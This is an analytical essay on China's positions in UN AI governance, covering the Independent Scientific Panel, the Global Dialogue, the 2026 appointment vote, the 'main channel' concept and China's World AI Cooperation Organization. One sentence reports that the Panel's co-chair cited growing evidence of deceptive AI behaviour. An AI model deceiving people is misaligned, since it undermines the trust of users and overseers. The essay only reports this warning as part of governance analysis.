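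Business lobbying gives this reply some support. ICC wanted the Panel to include private-sector scientists, and it wanted the Dialogue's results to stay non-binding so that the Dialogue would not become a negotiation over wording. But giving every government a seat does not guarantee a hearing for people whose government restricts their speech, the group human rights organizations worry about most.

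### What can be attributed to China

Kenya represented the bloc throughout the eight-month negotiation, and Iraq delivered its statements in March and August. China let both speak in its name, so it accepted the demand for a government plenary and an elected bureau, at least as an opening position. The statements do not show that China proposed either idea or cared about it more than other countries did. The UN's summary of the August debate reports no separate Chinese statement.

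China spoke for itself after the resolution passed. In February 2026, its representative asked the Panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. In June 2026, China endorsed the Panel's independence and objectivity and asked it to interact actively with member states. Judging by the UN's summary and transcript, China did not ask for a government plenary on either occasion, but states had already settled that question. Its support for independence in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what it wanted in 2025.

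### The appointment vote and the two Chinese members

The General Assembly appointed the Panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States, which had not blocked the resolution in August, requested a recorded vote on the names.

Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She cited sovereignty and said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote.

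The United States objected to the UN's role, so making the Panel more independent would not have resolved its objection. Ukraine objected to a particular member. Its representative said the expert nominated by Russia had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest.

The UN's summary records no such objection to the two Chinese members, Song Haitao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The resolution allows at most two members of any nationality. Like the other members, Song and Wang must disclose conflicts of interest.

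On 31 July 2026, Song spoke at a briefing that his government's mission in New York held to promote that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai and the newly founded WAICO. He talked about attending the conference, according to Xinhua's *中方在联合国举行2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议吹风会* (2026), which identifies him as a Panel member. The UN's technology envoy also spoke, so the event was not purely Chinese. The briefing shows how a government can use the Panel's standing without changing its reports, though it is not evidence that Beijing influences Song's scientific work.

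Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the Panel limits who can enter its meetings and see its documents. These limits protect the Panel's deliberations but do not stop a member from speaking at a government's event.

### Asking a non-prescriptive Panel for recommendations

At the same June meeting, Uruguay asked on the bloc's behalf whether the Panel's first report would contain recommendations that countries could act on, including some for developing countries. Bengio answered that the Panel does not make recommendations. If it did, he said, politics would quickly take over and the experts would find it hard to stick to the evidence. He left the choice of policies to governments in the Dialogue.

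The bloc was asking for more than it had sought in March 2025, when it wanted the Panel to supply assessments and the Dialogue to turn them into policy recommendations. The final text gave the Dialogue no clear power to do so, which may be why the bloc now wanted recommendations from the Panel's scientists.

China made much the same request in its own name after Bengio answered. Its delegate hoped that the report's recommendations would be practical and actionable, and wanted the Panel to identify good examples of international cooperation. The transcript is machine-generated, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the request for recommendations appears twice, so it is unlikely to be a transcription error. China runs training programmes and AI initiatives, and a list of good examples from the Panel could give them scientific approval.

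Not every member of the bloc agreed. India aligned itself with Uruguay's statement, then said in its own name that the Panel should avoid "policy prescription". Kenya, which had negotiated for the bloc, looked forward to the Panel's recommendations.

### China and the preliminary report

The Panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July. Before publication, any of the 40 members could have a disagreement recorded at the end of the report, but Bengio said in June that nobody had done so. Song and Wang therefore did not formally object to its warnings, though this does not mean that they agree with every sentence, and it does not commit their government. Ressa described the agreed text as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

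China's officials said little about the report in public. Xinhua's Russian-language account of Ambassador Jia Guide's speech in Geneva five days later does not mention the Panel's findings. Its account of the New York briefing on 31 July, where Ambassador Fu Cong praised China's own proposals, does not mention them either. Both are short news reports, so either ambassador may have said more.

State media did cover the findings. Xinhua's English-language *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and his reference to growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour. Xinhua's Chinese-language story quotes neither co-chair and does not mention deception. It does report the Panel's warning about evidence that comes too late, and says the gap between AI's capabilities and effective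 risk management could have catastrophic consequences.

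## The UN as "main channel" and China's own World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese officials want the UN to be the "main channel" of global AI governance. They rarely say how much power that would give the UN, or to what extent states may set up other bodies alongside it. China itself raised the question of other bodies in July 2025 when it proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an organization outside the UN system.

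### From a UN institution to a "main channel"

Xi Jinping put forward China's first formal proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, the same month Guterres set up the Advisory Body. The Initiative supported discussions "within the UN framework" on a new international institution to coordinate major questions of AI development, safety and governance, according to Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji of Fudan University in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程* (2026). This was a weak commitment, since China could support discussions without saying what powers the institution should have.

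The Advisory Body was also cautious, recommending only a small AI office and not a new agency. It thought, though, that if the risks grew, states might need a stronger institution that could monitor and enforce rules. In 2025 states created the Panel and the Dialogue, neither of which can give instructions to other organizations.

By then China was talking less about a new UN institution and more about the UN's general role. Jiang and Jiang trace the idea of the UN as the "main channel" through Chinese statements after October 2023, including a 2024 declaration and the July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, both issued at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Groups that China belongs to have adopted similar language. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, declared in July 2025 that international AI governance must rely on the UN system. Two months later the Shanghai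 Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian political and security grouping, supported a central role for the UN in decisions on AI.

### Ma Zhaoxu's five principles

China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, set the idea in a wider framework at the Dialogue's launch meeting in New York on 25 September 2025. The framework came from the Global Governance Initiative, a general proposal for reforming international institutions that Xi had presented at the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's summit in Tianjin a few weeks earlier. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), Ma applied five principles to AI:

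1. Sovereign equality: every country has a right to develop AI and take part in decisions about it, and developing countries deserve a greater voice.
2. International rule of law: states should uphold the UN Charter, resist "overstretching" national security and keep AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony".
3. Multilateralism: the UN should be the main channel, and states should coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.
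4. A people-centred approach: AI should advance human civilization and let all countries share its benefits.
5. Real actions: China will carry out the Compact and its own General Assembly resolution on capacity building.

The second principle puts China's complaint about foreign technology restrictions into legal language. The third contains the only reference to the "main channel", a term Ma did not define. He set an ambitious goal for it, a gradual move towards "a global AI governance framework" and widely accepted standards, but offered the UN no new powers or money.

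Ma praised Guterres and the negotiators of the August resolution, and promised support for the Secretary-General's "relevant initiatives and practical measures". He did not mention the Advisory Body or the AI office it had recommended. He therefore endorsed two of the Advisory Body's ideas, the Panel and the Dialogue, in the form that states had accepted, but not its report as a whole.

In the same speech, Ma said China looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between WAICO and the Dialogue. He did not explain how an organization and an annual meeting with different members would work together.

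### What a main channel would do

Officials have not defined "main channel", but Jiang and Jiang have. In their view, its role is to bring scattered institutions together, align their norms and provide public goods, with the active cooperation of other participants. It does not have exclusive authority over AI governance. They distinguish it from a dominant regulator, which can impose rules, and from a coordinator, which they regard as having a narrower technical function. The definition is their own, based on Chinese diplomatic language and on what the UN already does, so it does not bind the government.

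Under this definition, a state can found a new AI organization without undermining the UN, as long as the organization follows norms agreed at the UN and connects its work to the UN's. The UN must also be able to bring that work together, and Jiang and Jiang doubt that it can yet.

A July 2025 ITU inventory covers 729 AI projects in 53 UN entities, 79 percent more projects than a year earlier. But no single department coordinates all this work with that of bodies outside the UN, and overlapping mandates can lead agencies to compete.

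The UN's rules on AI are also weak, since most are guidelines, ethical principles or voluntary pledges. Binding treaties on weapons and discrimination may cover some uses of AI, but states have not settled how. Jiang and Jiang give the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which could apply to using AI to develop such weapons. The search for consensus also keeps sensitive subjects, such as military AI, off the agenda.

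The UN also faces problems from outside. Competition over AI tempts governments to loosen regulation, and Jiang and Jiang see signs of this in the European Union's plans to simplify its rules. Governments can also make AI rules outside the UN. The EU has its AI Act, the G7 group of large advanced economies has a separate process, and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. Smaller groups can decide faster because their members have more in common, so some states may lose interest in the UN's agenda.

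The two scholars apply this warning unevenly. They list Western bodies among the UN's competitors, but treat AI centres that China set up with BRICS and with Southeast Asian countries as contributions to the main channel. They do not discuss WAICO, although China had proposed it ten months before their article appeared. By their own reasoning, a new organization led by one major AI power could also draw attention away from the UN.

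### The American objection

The United States rejects even the general aim of China's proposal. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, told a Security Council debate in September 2025 that his government firmly opposed any attempt by international bodies to exercise centralized control and global governance of AI. Jiang and Jiang quote him in Chinese translation and call the American position unilateralism.

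Their article also describes what the United States wants instead, citing a study of the Dialogue by Laura Caroli and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank. On this account, the United States hopes to lead by spreading its products, standards and governance model until other countries treat American AI as the global baseline. It can pursue that goal through trade and alliances, without a UN agreement.

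Kratsios's objection does not really apply to the main channel as Jiang and Jiang define it, because they expressly reject exclusive authority. It applies more to Ma's goal of a global framework with common standards. Governments would adopt such standards by consensus, at least in principle, but companies might still have to follow them in many markets. The Panel and the Dialogue cannot impose such standards, so the American objection is mostly about powers the UN might gain in the future.

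The UN would be much less useful as a main channel without the United States, which is home to many of the leading AI companies. The UN cannot coordinate the work of governments that refuse to take part. China can fairly say that it gives the UN more political support than Washington does, but that is a low standard and does not explain why China needed another organization.

### WAICO from proposal to agreement

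Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in July 2025. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, dates the initiative to 26 July. China's foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. According to Jiang and Jiang, the plan calls for AI to serve as an international public good and affirms the UN as the main channel. China restated its support for the UN and proposed an organization outside it at the same conference.

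The timing also contrasted China with the United States, which had published its own AI Action Plan three days earlier. That plan called for faster innovation, more infrastructure and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security.

In June 2026 China presented a white paper on global governance, said it was speeding up preparations for WAICO, and invited all parties to join the organization, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China.

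The agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). WAICO is not a UN agency, and its commitment to the Charter's purposes does not make it answerable to the General Assembly. This is a clear departure from the 2023 Initiative, which supported discussing an institution within the UN framework.

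The World AI Cooperation Organization plans to focus on three areas of work, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). Its first priority is capacity building through training, technical cooperation, joint research and policy exchanges. It also plans to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, encourage industrial cooperation and support open-source development. Finally, it is meant to support the UN and help carry out the Compact.

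RCC lists other functions, including harmonizing technical standards and making AI systems work with one another. These could have more lasting effects than training courses, because the standards a country chooses can limit which suppliers it can use later.

The agreement also covers membership, structure and decision-making. CCTV says members will respect sovereign equality and build the organization through consultation, but does not report how they will vote, who will pay or how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. China's influence will depend largely on the voting and funding rules. China will have to persuade the other members if each has one vote and they share the costs, but it could shape the work even without extra votes if it pays for most of the staff and programmes.

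### Who has joined

The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. These add up to 29 if China is counted separately from the 12 Asian countries, which implies that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were not among the first signatories.

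The African members include Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The Asian members include Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. RCC also lists Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Brazil and Indonesia give the group more weight than it would have with only China's closest political partners, since both are large democracies that also have reasons to keep good relations with Washington.

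Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total had reached 38 by 19 August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

WAICO's rapid growth shows real interest, but it has only about a fifth as many members as the UN. Even if all of them belonged to the Group of 77 and China, they would make up less than a third of that bloc, and some, such as Russia and Belarus, are not in it. Most of the bloc's governments have not signed, although Xi called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South.

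Signing is only the first step toward ratification, which China's legislature completed on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The decision, which Beijing Daily printed as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is one sentence long and contains no reservation. At the same session, the legislators removed Li Lecheng, who had led China's delegation to the first Dialogue, as industry minister. Xinhua gives no reason for his removal.

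Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China had been the first country to ratify. In Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), he still spoke of a preparatory process and promised to get the organization running. In early November, then, WAICO had 38 founding members but had not begun normal work. Any judgement of its effect on the UN must rest mainly on its design and its founders' statements.

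### A complement to the UN or a rival

China's case that WAICO complements the UN begins with Guterres's support. He attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Two weeks later, his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, spoke at the New York briefing where Ambassador Fu Cong promoted China's proposals. UN leaders were evidently willing to associate publicly with China's efforts.

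Guterres's phrase is weaker support than it looks because it connects WAICO with an earlier Chinese proposal, not with a task that states have assigned to the UN. In the same speech, he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries could not govern AI. China can use those words to defend an organization open to new members, but they are an even better argument for the General Assembly.

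The practical case is stronger. The Panel and the Dialogue have no budget, so somebody else will have to provide much of the training and equipment that poorer countries want. WAICO could do that while the UN remains the place where all governments discuss rules. CCTV reports that WAICO plans to explore cooperation with the UN, which would fit the role that Jiang and Jiang give to other participants. But this plan falls short of an agreed division of labour, and WAICO could also deliver Chinese programmes with little UN involvement.

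China Economic Review, summarizing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". WAICO is legally outside the UN, but that alone doesn't make it a rival, because the OECD also works on AI outside the UN and many governments take part in both the OECD and the UN. Chinese critics of the Western bodies and Western governments that use the OECD to develop common principles can hardly object to this comparison.

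Overlapping work is a better reason for concern. In his 2025 speech, Ma linked aligning governance rules and technical standards to the UN's role as main channel. RCC now lists harmonizing standards among WAICO's main functions. The ITU already works on AI standards and held an international summit on them with two other standards organizations in Seoul in December 2025. WAICO will strengthen the UN's work if it helps its members adopt those standards, but if the members agree on separate standards first and then defend them as a group at the ITU, the UN will become a place where blocs negotiate over rules made elsewhere.

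Some of WAICO's supporters also expect it to be more than a training organization. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading international institution shaping the future of global AI, according to Xinhua. His hope is hard to reconcile with a purely supporting role, although it is not Chinese policy.

China has opportunities to influence WAICO because it proposed the organization, hosts its headquarters and has many companies that could supply its members. The plan to match buyers with suppliers could bring those companies business, even if participation is voluntary and the recipients benefit. This does not prove that China controls WAICO's decisions. Brazil, Indonesia and Russia have their own interests and may resist an organization that mainly serves Chinese exporters.

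WAICO's rules also don't appear to force countries to take sides. CCTV says that members remain free to cooperate with others and will face no unnecessary restrictions on their AI development. This makes membership easier to accept, but it also suggests that WAICO will do little to restrain dangerous AI. China did not choose WAICO as a way to impose the kind of monitoring and enforcement that the Advisory Body thought might one day be necessary.

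The pressure to choose may come from Washington instead. Stanciuc reports that in August 2026 the United States was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camp. The letter may change or never be sent, but if Washington insists on that choice, even a WAICO that works closely with the UN could deepen the divisions that the UN, as the main channel, is supposed to bridge.
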